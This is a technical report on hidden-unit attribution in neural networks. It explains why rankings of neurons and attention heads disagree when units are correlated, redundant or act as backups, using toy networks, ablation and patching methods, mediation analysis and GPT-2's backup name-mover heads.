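# Attribution scores for correlated hidden units and why neuron rankings disagree

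## Hidden units, attribution scores and correlation

An attribution score measures how much one internal part of a neural network contributes to a chosen output. Researchers score thousands of parts at once and treat the sorted list as a ranking of importance. This works well enough when each part has a separate function. But many parts of trained networks carry overlapping signals, so the ranking depends partly on how the scoring method divides credit for shared signals.

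### From activations to rankings

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. A hidden unit is an internal component whose value an experimenter can read and change. It is usually a single neuron, which is one entry in one of these lists, and its value on a given input is called its activation.

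Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, each layer adds to this list twice. First, attention heads running in parallel bring in information from other positions in the text. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It expands the list into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 14,336 of them in every layer. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each token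 that could come next. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

One cheap way to score a neuron is to multiply its activation by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, do this for Llama-3.1-8B. With *h* for the activation and *p* for the probability of the model's favourite next token, their score is

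score = | *h* × ∂ log *p* / ∂*h* |

and on every prompt they keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Other methods remove the unit and measure the damage, or average its effect over many situations. All of them end in a number per unit, and so in an order.

People use that order to prune, edit and audit models. Pruning deletes the units at the bottom to make a model smaller, and a poor ranking can sharply reduce its accuracy. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) compared two rankings of the same attention heads that differed only in which part of the model's text they scored. Pruning by the worse one lowered a small reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics by 27.6 percentage points more than pruning by the other. Editing changes the units at the top. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026)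 scored the rows of a model's weight matrices by how much each favoured complying with harmful requests over harmless ones. Each row produces one output number, and the paper calls it a neuron. Setting the top 1 or 2% of rows to zero raised the refusal rate on hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%; the rate for hateful requests had been 49%. An auditor may leave the model unchanged and read the top of the list as an account of where a behaviour comes from.

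### Correlated, redundant and backup units

Two units are correlated if their activations rise and fall together over the data. They are redundant if either can sustain the output when the other is removed. A backup unit has little effect on the output of the intact model and more once another unit is removed. Recording activations is enough to measure correlation but not redundancy, which depends on how the rest of the network uses those activations.

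Correlation without redundancy is easy to build. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, give a recipe: copy a unit, then split its outgoing weight into a large positive and a large negative part. Suppose the original weight was 1 and the two copies get 5.5 and −4.5. When both have activation 1, their joint contribution is still 1. Delete one copy and the contribution becomes −4.5; delete the other and it becomes 5.5. The copies are perfectly correlated, and the network can spare neither. (Casper and colleagues themselves use "redundant" for units whose activations are linear combinations of others, which is closer to what "correlated" means here.)

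Two units can be redundant without being correlated. If units P and Q switch on and off independently and the output is min(1, *p* + *q*), their correlation over the data is zero, but on an input where both are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a more realistic example in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both promote the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two neurons may have nearly the same effect even though they respond to different things.

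In the backup case, one unit is inactive until another is removed. Suppose unit M copies a binary signal *s*, so *m* = *s*, and a later unit N computes *n* = *s*(1 − *m*), with output *m* + *n*. While M works, N is 0 on every input, so its correlation with M is undefined. Removing M sets *m* to 0, so *n* becomes equal to *s* and the output stays the same.

Earlier work often conflated correlation with redundancy. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) grouped the 9,984 neurons of the language model BERT by the correlation of their activations, kept one random neuron per group, and found that they could discard 85% without losing accuracy. Their groups included neurons with correlations as low as about 0.3. More importantly, they measured accuracy using new classifiers trained on the remaining activations. The result shows that 15% of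 the neurons hold the information those classifiers need, but not that BERT would still work with the other 85% switched off, because its own later layers were not adapted to the change.

*Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether similarity indicates redundancy. The researchers switched off one attention head in an image model, turned a second head in the same layer up or down to whatever strength helped most, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The rank correlation between similarity and repair was 0.02 when similarity was measured by attention patterns and 0.01 when it was measured by the direction of the heads' contributions. The best substitute also changed with the input. For a given head, the substitute that was most often the best was so on only 31% of the images. Similarity failed to predict success even though the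 test allows rescaling, which makes it more lenient than the definition of redundancy above.

Training can produce many units that can be deleted at random with little effect without producing many correlated units, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues trained two series of image classifiers of increasing width that differed only in how the initial weights were set. In one series, the wider networks mostly gained units that could be deleted at random without disturbing the network, while in the other they mostly gained correlated units.

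### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers met the same difficulty long before anyone analysed neural networks. On the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Mueller applies two standard problem cases for this theory to neural networks. The first is overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient alone. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under this test. The second is preemption, where one cause acts before another can. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown, so the test fails to count her throw as a cause.

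Overdetermination corresponds to redundant units that are active together, and preemption corresponds to a unit with a backup. Mueller classes the backup heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, as preemption, along with the self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents in larger models. Mueller expects removing units one at a time to find the first cause and miss its backup, but this finds the first cause only if the backup is imperfect. In the toy case above, N fully compensates for the loss of M, so removing M alone reveals neither unit.

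In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and suspected that most shared effects add up, so that each unit has a measurable effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has since provided evidence of such overdetermination. They studied connections between the components of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". They replaced activations with those from an altered sentence, then did the reverse, restoring original activations while the model ran on the altered sentence. They classed connections that mattered only when restored as inputs to OR gates, where any one input is enough. Deleting a single OR connection hardly changed the output, but this is partly because the sorting had already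 excluded connections whose removal had a clear effect. Stronger evidence is that the connections entering an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads to which earlier research had assigned the same function.

Shilov and colleagues have the clearest numbers. They found six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". On 100 prompts they switched off every other MLP neuron in those layers, apart from four that are active almost everywhere, and tried all 64 subsets of the six. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities have not moved:

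| Neurons removed from the group of six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06 |
| any single one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| the strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| those two and a third | 2.20 |
| all six | 4.56 |

They call this "redundant voting". It differs slightly from the Suzy and Billy case because no single neuron is enough. The strongest alone leaves a divergence of 0.68, though several pairs nearly reproduce the whole group's effect. Redundancy is also far from universal. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

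Older and cruder evidence also points to considerable redundancy. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested rankings of neurons in small image classifiers by deleting neurons cumulatively from one end of the ranking, because deleting them one at a time often changed almost nothing. Whether a unit is redundant depends on which output is measured, though. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports pruning apparently redundant attention heads in three models. Language modelling held up on the benchmark used to choose the heads, but verbatim reproduction of memorised text fell by 44 to 94%.

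### Two example networks

This report compares the methods on two networks small enough to solve by hand. Each has three hidden units, A, B and C, whose activations *a*, *b* and *c* are either 0 or 1. A and B always have the same activation, and C's activation is independent of theirs. Each activation is 1 on half of the inputs.

Example network 1: *y* = min(1, *a* + 2*b*) + 0.4*c*

Example network 2: *y* = 2*a* + 0*b* + 1.5*c*

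Only four combinations occur, each on a quarter of the inputs.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Output of network 1 | Output of network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

The case to explain is the last row, where all three units are on. In network 1, the first term cannot exceed 1. Either A or B alone brings it to 1, despite B's larger weight. With both on, the sum inside the bracket is 3, but the term is still capped at 1. A and B are correlated and redundant here, and the first term is overdetermined. In network 2, they are just as strongly correlated, but B has an outgoing weight of zero, so it cannot substitute for A.

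The table doesn't show which unit the output depends on. On these inputs, network 2 behaves exactly like *y* = 2*b* + 1.5*c*, with the roles of A and B exchanged, and network 1 behaves like *y* = *a* + 0.4*c*. An investigator has to look at the weights or set A and B to different values, which no input does.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Jaccard overlap compares the top units in two rankings by dividing the number of units in both top sets by the number in either. Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). For *n* units without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a unit's two ranks.

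Suppose one method orders five units V, W, X, Y, Z and another orders them W, X, V, Y, Z. The top two are V and W on the first list and W and X on the second. The two pairs share one of three distinct units, a Jaccard overlap of 1/3. The rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so Σ*d*² is 6 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. However, the methods rank different units first, so their top-one overlap is zero. A fairly high Spearman correlation can therefore occur even when two methods disagree about the top units, which are the ones editors and auditors use.

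Spearman correlation averages zero for unrelated rankings. Jaccard overlap has no such fixed floor. Take two random selections, each containing a fraction *k* of *N* units. A unit lands in both with probability *k*², so they share about *k*²*N* units, and their union holds about 2*kN* − *k*²*N*. Dividing gives

chance overlap ≈ *k*/(2 − *k*)

for large *N*. At *k* = 1% that is 0.5%, and at *k* = 30% it is 18%.

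Eswar and colleagues compared layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score backwards through the layers in shares, with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference state. For refusal, the top 1% of rows under the two methods had a Jaccard overlap of 0.03 to 0.06. This is six to twelve times chance but still small, since an overlap of 0.05 means that nearly a tenth of each list appears on the other. When they instead ranked rows by importance for ordinary text and took 30% of them, the average overlap among their attribution methods was 0.63 to 0.68. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and identity is 1, the two results are roughly 0.04 and 0.58. The gap is real, but the larger figure overstates how well the methods agree, because it averages over three pairs, two of which compare a method with a consensus ranking built partly from that same method.

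### What can change a ranking

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of attribution methods for input features, argues that disagreement between two methods is informative only if they share the same output, baseline, path and way of perturbing the input. Otherwise they compute different quantities and need not agree. The same applies to hidden units, so it makes sense to check for such differences before blaming a method.

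Sometimes rankings disagree because they come from different attribution methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares rankings of GPT-2's components on the Mary-and-John task. Most methods largely agree on the heads that earlier research identified. But one head in layer 9 scores high under relevance propagation and methods that learn which components to keep, and among the lowest under integrated gradients and direct intervention.

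Attribution scores can also depend on the baseline, the reference state that represents a unit's absence, because setting an activation to zero is a different intervention from setting it to its average. The effect can be small. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the accuracy lost when components were set to zero correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with the accuracy lost when they were set to their average. Those figures are for removing whole sets of components, and a ranking of single units could be more sensitive to the baseline.

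Rankings also depend on which part of the model's output is scored. In Mishra's pruning experiments, the ranking of heads by their effect on the final answer correlated at only 0.12 to 0.35 with the ranking by their effect on the reasoning before it. The model had usually already stated the answer in its reasoning, so repeating it took almost no further computation, and there was almost no effect to measure.

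A ranking can change almost completely with the data sample. When Mishra split the calibration data in half and scored single MLP neurons on each half, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.059, which is close to chance. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.781. Retraining the network from a different random start can also reorder the units, even when the new network performs just as well.

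## Scoring a unit by removing it

The most direct way to score a hidden unit is to remove it and measure how the output changes. The best argument for this method is that it measures an effect in the actual network rather than in an approximation of it, and anyone with the weights can repeat the run and get the same number. A pruner can also use the score to see how much damage deleting that one unit would do. Reading a unit's activations does not show whether the model relies on them. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) that activations may contain information the model never uses.

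In example network 2, removal distinguishes the two correlated units. Setting A to zero lowers the output from 3.5 to 1.5, while setting B to zero leaves it at 3.5. The removal scores of A, B and C are 2, 0 and 1.5, which match the weights.

### What to put in the unit's place

The later layers need some number where the unit's activation was, so removing a unit really means replacing its value. Let *y*(*x*) be the output on input *x*, and let *y*(*x*; *hᵢ* ← *v*) be the output when an experimenter overwrites the activation of unit *i* with *v* and lets the later layers recompute. Then

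removal score of unit *i* = *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*; *hᵢ* ← *v*)

usually averaged over many inputs. The methods differ in the choice of *v*.

| Method | Replacement value *v* |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of *hᵢ* over a dataset |
| Resample ablation | *hᵢ*(*x*′), for another input *x*′ drawn from the dataset |
| Activation patching | *hᵢ*(*x*′), for an input *x*′ chosen to differ from *x* in a particular respect |

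Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching because the choice of second input determines what the experiment tests. If the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the units that process the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that track the language. But patching misses units that have the same activation on both inputs. For example, a unit that signals only that the answer should be a country has the same activation on "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", so it scores zero however much the answer depends on it.

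The 2023 paper *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* also argues for using values from real inputs, because zeros and averages can take a model too far from any state it would normally reach. Whether this problem undermines removal scores altogether is a separate dispute from which replacement to use.

### Removing units from example network 1

Example network 1 computes *y* = min(1, *a* + 2*b*) + 0.4*c*. With all three units on, the output is 1.4. Zero ablation gives:

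| Units set to zero | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0 |
| B | 1.4 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 1 |

C ranks first. A and B tie for last with scores of zero, although together they supply 1 of the output's 1.4. The scores are correct, since deleting A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both of these bottom-ranked units removes 71% of it.

Rescoring after each deletion doesn't determine whether A or B is more important, because once either is removed, the other has a removal score of 1. The order of deletion therefore decides which one looks important.

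With mean ablation, even the joint effect disappears. A and B are each on for half of the inputs, so their averages are 0.5. Replacing both gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 inside the bracket, which is still above the cap, so the effect is 0. The effect of ablating C is 0.2. If an experimenter instead copies the values of A and B together from one random input, the average effect is 0.5, because both are off on half of the inputs.

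We can instead start with every unit off and switch on one at a time. A or B alone raises the output by 1, and C alone raises it by 0.4. This reverses the ranking, so A and B tie for first and C is last. These scores are also flawed, because they add up to 2.4 while the network produces only 1.4.

### Clean runs and corrupted runs

The same reversal occurs in patching, which uses an ordinary (clean) input and an altered (corrupted) one. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, from denoising, which copies them the other way. In the example above, removing units from the full network corresponds to noising, and switching them on from the empty state corresponds to denoising.

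Removing a unit from a clean run misses either-or redundancy. When A is removed, B still keeps the first term at its cap. Restoring A into a corrupted run avoids this problem because B is off, so the score reflects what A does alone. But restoring misses units that work only together. Suppose the output is min(*a*, *b*), which is 1 only when both units are on. Removing either unit from the clean run lowers the output by 1, but restoring either into the corrupted run adds nothing because the other is still off.

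Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain a behaviour and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it, and warn that neither implies the other. Denoising is harder to interpret for units in later layers. In their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only that neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", even though the head was needed to produce that activation, because it already contains the result of everything upstream.

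One response is to run both tests, as Chen and colleagues did to identify OR gates in GPT-2 small. They classify connections that only noising finds as inputs to AND gates, where every input is needed, and connections that both tests find as additive. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also uses both tests. Combining them adds little computation, but the classification depends on the cutoffs. If one test keeps many more connections than the other, additive connections end up in the wrong class.

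Chen and colleagues also measured how much the circuits found by noising vary with the random seed, repeating the search with 30 seeds on the Mary-and-John task. With 1,000 connections per circuit, a method that learns which connections to keep produced circuits that differed from one another by about 90 more connections under noising alone than under the combined test. For a gradient-based method the increase was under 5, but they attribute this to the method missing OR connections altogether. The combined circuits reproduced the model's output no better than the noising circuits did, but they included more of the connections whose joint removal damages the task.

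### The natural indirect effect

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, explains what these patching scores estimate. It divides a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is the mediator, and the question is how much of the drug's total effect comes through it.

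Holding aspirin fixed while giving the drug isolates the direct effect. No variable can be held fixed to isolate the indirect one, because the drug would go on acting directly. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken with it. With *x* for treatment, *x*\* for no treatment and *Z* for the mediator, the average natural indirect effect is

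E[ *Y*(*x*\*, *Z*(*x*)) ] − E[ *Y*(*x*\*) ]

This is hard to measure in medicine, because it requires knowing what the same patient would do both with and without the drug, but in a neural network it takes a few runs. Vig and colleagues applied the idea to neurons and attention heads, with the input as the treatment and the unit as the mediator. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence, set the neuron to the value it takes for "man", and measured how much the ratio changed.

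Pearl's formula describes restoring: the input stays at its reference value and only the mediator changes. Later work in epidemiology renamed this quantity the pure indirect effect (PIE) and used "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for the version that starts from the treated state. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, follow the later convention, so that with clean input *x* and corrupted input *x*′:

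PIE = *y*(*x*′; *hᵢ* ← *hᵢ*(*x*)) − *y*(*x*′)

NIE = *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*; *hᵢ* ← *hᵢ*(*x*′))

Denoising measures the first and noising measures the second.

### Interaction effects

The June 2026 paper by Vaidyanathan and colleagues is about the difference between these two quantities. Subtracting one from the other gives

INT = *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*; *hᵢ* ← *hᵢ*(*x*′)) − *y*(*x*′; *hᵢ* ← *hᵢ*(*x*)) + *y*(*x*′)

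so NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction term INT is the amount by which the unit's effect depends on the state of everything that bypasses it. In a transformer there is always a bypass, because the residual stream carries information around every head and every MLP. The toy cases show what its sign means:

| Unit | PIE (restoring) | NIE (removing) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in example network 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
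| C in example network 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A when the output is min(*a*, *b*) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what limits the size of the term. Let *u* be the change in the unit's output between the two inputs, *r* the change in the bypass, and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the rest of the network, averaged over the region between the runs. Then

INT = *u*ᵀ*Hr*, and |INT| ≤ ‖*u*‖ × ‖*r*‖ × (the largest curvature in that region)

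The bound therefore shrinks when the clean and patched activations are close. If the rest of the network is affine there (linear plus a constant), the curvature is zero, and so is the interaction, however far apart the activations are. Removing and restoring agree on example network 2 because it is affine. Example network 1 is not affine because of its cap.

The theorem sets an upper bound on the interaction but does not prove that it grows with distance, which was found by experiment. When the researchers gradually moved six heads of GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted activations, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

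Their main experiment ranked all the attention heads in a model by NIE and again by PIE, using exact patching. In GPT-2 small, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ by one word between singular and plural. It was 0.919 on the Mary-and-John task when the corrupted prompt swaps the names, but 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. On the same task in GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. The lowest correlation was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on the task of predicting a year later than a given one.

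Individual heads move a long way. These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs for GPT-2 small, in units of the logit gap between the right and the wrong name, with ranks out of 144:

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | copies a name to the output | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
| Layer 9, head 6 | copies a name to the output | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
| Layer 8, head 6 | steers copying away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) |
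| Layer 5, head 5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) |
| Layer 10, head 7 | promotes the wrong name | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) |

The head that ranks first by removal ranks 133rd by restoration. Both measurements are correct, but neither rank alone defines the head's importance.

An attribution method can do well on some benchmarks without having to divide credit for a joint effect. Developers often test these methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, because the right answer is available. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. The compiler gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so effects mostly add.

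### Why the obvious remedies fail

The simplest remedy is to score heads by restoring them instead of removing them. This recovers the name-copying heads but misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Earlier research had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Removal ranks all nine detecting heads in the top 26, while restoration ranks only one of them there. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so a restored detecting head has no repetition to detect.

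Another remedy is to choose more similar prompts, which shrinks the interaction. With swapped names, the two rankings nearly match, but both miss heads that help detect repeated names. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so these heads hardly change between the two runs. The rankings agree because the experiment no longer tests what these heads do. Removal now leaves four of them outside the top 26, including the one that had ranked second.

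Patching whole groups is more promising, but it brings in interactions between the members. For a group *S*, the joint removal effect is

effect(*S*) = Σ NIE(*i*) + Σ xINT(*T*)

where the second sum runs over every subset *T* of two or more units, and xINT(*T*) is what that subset adds beyond its smaller parts. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit gap by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit intact, removing the other 118 heads cost 1.44. With the circuit gone, removing them *raised* the gap by 1.08. A group score thus depends on what surrounds the group, just as a unit's score does.

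Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the interaction is worth reporting as information about the mechanism. They take the idea from Ikram and VanderWeele's *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015), which uses the example of acid reflux. Reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but in their simplified account it heals if the reflux stops. Treating the inflammation would therefore prevent cancer in someone with reflux, but inflammation without reflux would do no lasting harm. A doctor would want to know that the whole effect is interaction.

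This conclusion seems right for attribution too. The equation NIE = PIE + INT is an algebraic identity, so it holds in any network. The removal score is still a valid measure of what happens when a unit is removed, but it is a mistake to read it as the unit's own contribution. The claim that the signs of INT reveal functional roles has weaker support. It rests mainly on one unusually well-studied circuit in a small model, and a head's overall INT doesn't show which heads it interacts with. The heads that detect the repeated name and those that promote the wrong name both have positive INT, yet their interactions with the same steering heads have opposite signs.

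### Removing units in groups

Defenders of removal can reply that the problem is testing units one at a time. Amjad and colleagues found that deleting many neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the separate deletions, as expected if the neurons are redundant. In a small example from the year-prediction task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one early MLP of GPT-2 small lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating the next one alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107.

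Finding the groups is difficult. Mueller suggests greedy search as a reasonable compromise. Vig and colleagues had used it to build up sets of heads, adding the head with the largest extra effect at each step, and ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144. On example network 1, however, greedy removal selects C first, after which removing either A or B alone has no further effect on the output. Greedy restoration selects A or B first, then C, after which restoring the remaining unit adds nothing. This recovers a set that sustains the output, but the choice between A and B is arbitrary.

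Mueller also recommends testing in both directions, by ablating units when they are active and injecting high activations when they are inactive. This detects A and B but can still miss a unit that needs one partner on and another off, because neither starting state provides that combination.

### Degree of responsibility

Another reply is to keep scoring single units but to count how much else must change before the unit makes a difference. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper that dates from the early 2000s, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

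1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on that cause. Something that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has responsibility 1, since any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others must switch before one vote is decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. When Suzy and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together, each throw gets 1/2.

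The definition can also separate a working unit from its backup. It lets an experimenter hold other variables at their actual values without counting that as a change. In the earlier toy case, where unit N takes over only if M fails, the output drops when M is removed and N is held at its actual value of 0. M therefore scores 1 and N scores 0, whereas plain removal gave both 0.

For a network, someone first has to turn the output into a yes-or-no outcome, and the ranking can depend on how. These are the degrees for example network 1 with all units on, when each unit can only be on or off:

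| Outcome to explain | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| output is at least 1.2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| output is at least 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| output is at least 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A and B always tie and never score zero, which improves on removal. As the threshold falls, C goes from ranking first, to ranking last, to tying with A and B. Responsibility does not measure the size of an effect, so the weights 1 and 0.4 affect the scores only through the threshold.

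*AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in systems of several AI agents, uses the same measure and notes that the degrees need not add up to one, so they are not shares of a total. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes another limit. Suppose units 1 and 3 can jointly change an outcome, and so can units 2 and 3. All three get 1/2, although unit 3 belongs to both pairs. Shapley values, by contrast, take account of every combination in which a unit matters.

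Researchers already use the measure on classifiers. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) treats it as an attribution score for input features. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds every cause of a prediction and, for each cause, the smallest set of other variables needed to expose it.

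### The cost in runs

Scoring *n* units by removal takes *n* runs per prompt, plus one for the intact model. Adding restoration roughly doubles that. Testing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 further runs, and testing every subset takes 2ⁿ in all. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small:

| Sets tested | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|
| single heads | 144 |
| pairs | 10,296 |
| triples | 487,344 |
| all subsets | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

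Removing units in pairs is practical for heads in a small model. It quickly becomes impractical for neurons, because a single MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B contains more than 100 million pairs, and testing them all on 1,000 prompts would take more than 100 billion runs. Removing pairs is also not enough when three units can each sustain the output, because removing any two of them leaves the output unchanged.

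Responsibility is also hard to compute. To show that *k* is 3, you have to rule out every way of changing two or fewer other units, and to show that a unit is not a cause at all, you may have to rule out every way of changing any number of them. Chockler and Halpern cite a proof that even deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete when every variable is either on or off, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

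Testing every subset of units becomes practical once another method has reduced the candidates to a small group. Shilov and colleagues could test all 64 subsets of their six vowel neurons because they had already found the group by other means.

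## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-documented case of redundant units in a language model by accident. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they were tracing how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences, which introduce two names, repeat one and should end with the other. When they switched off the three attention heads that supplied the answer, the model still answered almost as well as before.

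### The name-completion circuit

Researchers call this task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The gap between the two logits, called the answer margin here, averaged 3.56.

Wang and colleagues traced the answer through three steps. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" occurs twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, the second the head), then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared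 with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, attend to a name and lower its logit.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from sentences containing unrelated names, the answer margin fell by only 5%. They then measured again which heads wrote the answer directly to the output, and labelled the eight most influential backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the original three, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two favour the repeated name. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards robustness to missing parts.

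The 26-head circuit was still incomplete with the backup heads included. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently, by up to 3.09 logits.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Self-repair is the general name for later components compensating when an earlier one is removed. McGrath and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect*, observed it after removing whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads in several model families on ordinary training text. Their measure is

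self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit, ignoring anything later layers do with that output. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Later layers showed self-repair in every model tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

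Two of the mechanisms Rushing and Nanda identified compensate for a removed head without any backup head. In the first, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies whatever is left. They estimate that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, and describe the figure as a rough indication. The second is anti-erasure, in which a later neuron normally subtracts part of what a head adds. If the head adds *x* and the neuron responds with −0.7*x*, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*.

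Rushing and Nanda also report that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been removed from the model, so the term "backup" describes what these heads do on one narrow task.

### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proposed a way to find backups systematically. They first measured how much redundancy there was to find, using prompts on which the intact margin was 2.57:

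| Heads set to zero | Separate effects added up | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The model can spare either group but not both. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times the damage that their separate scores predict.

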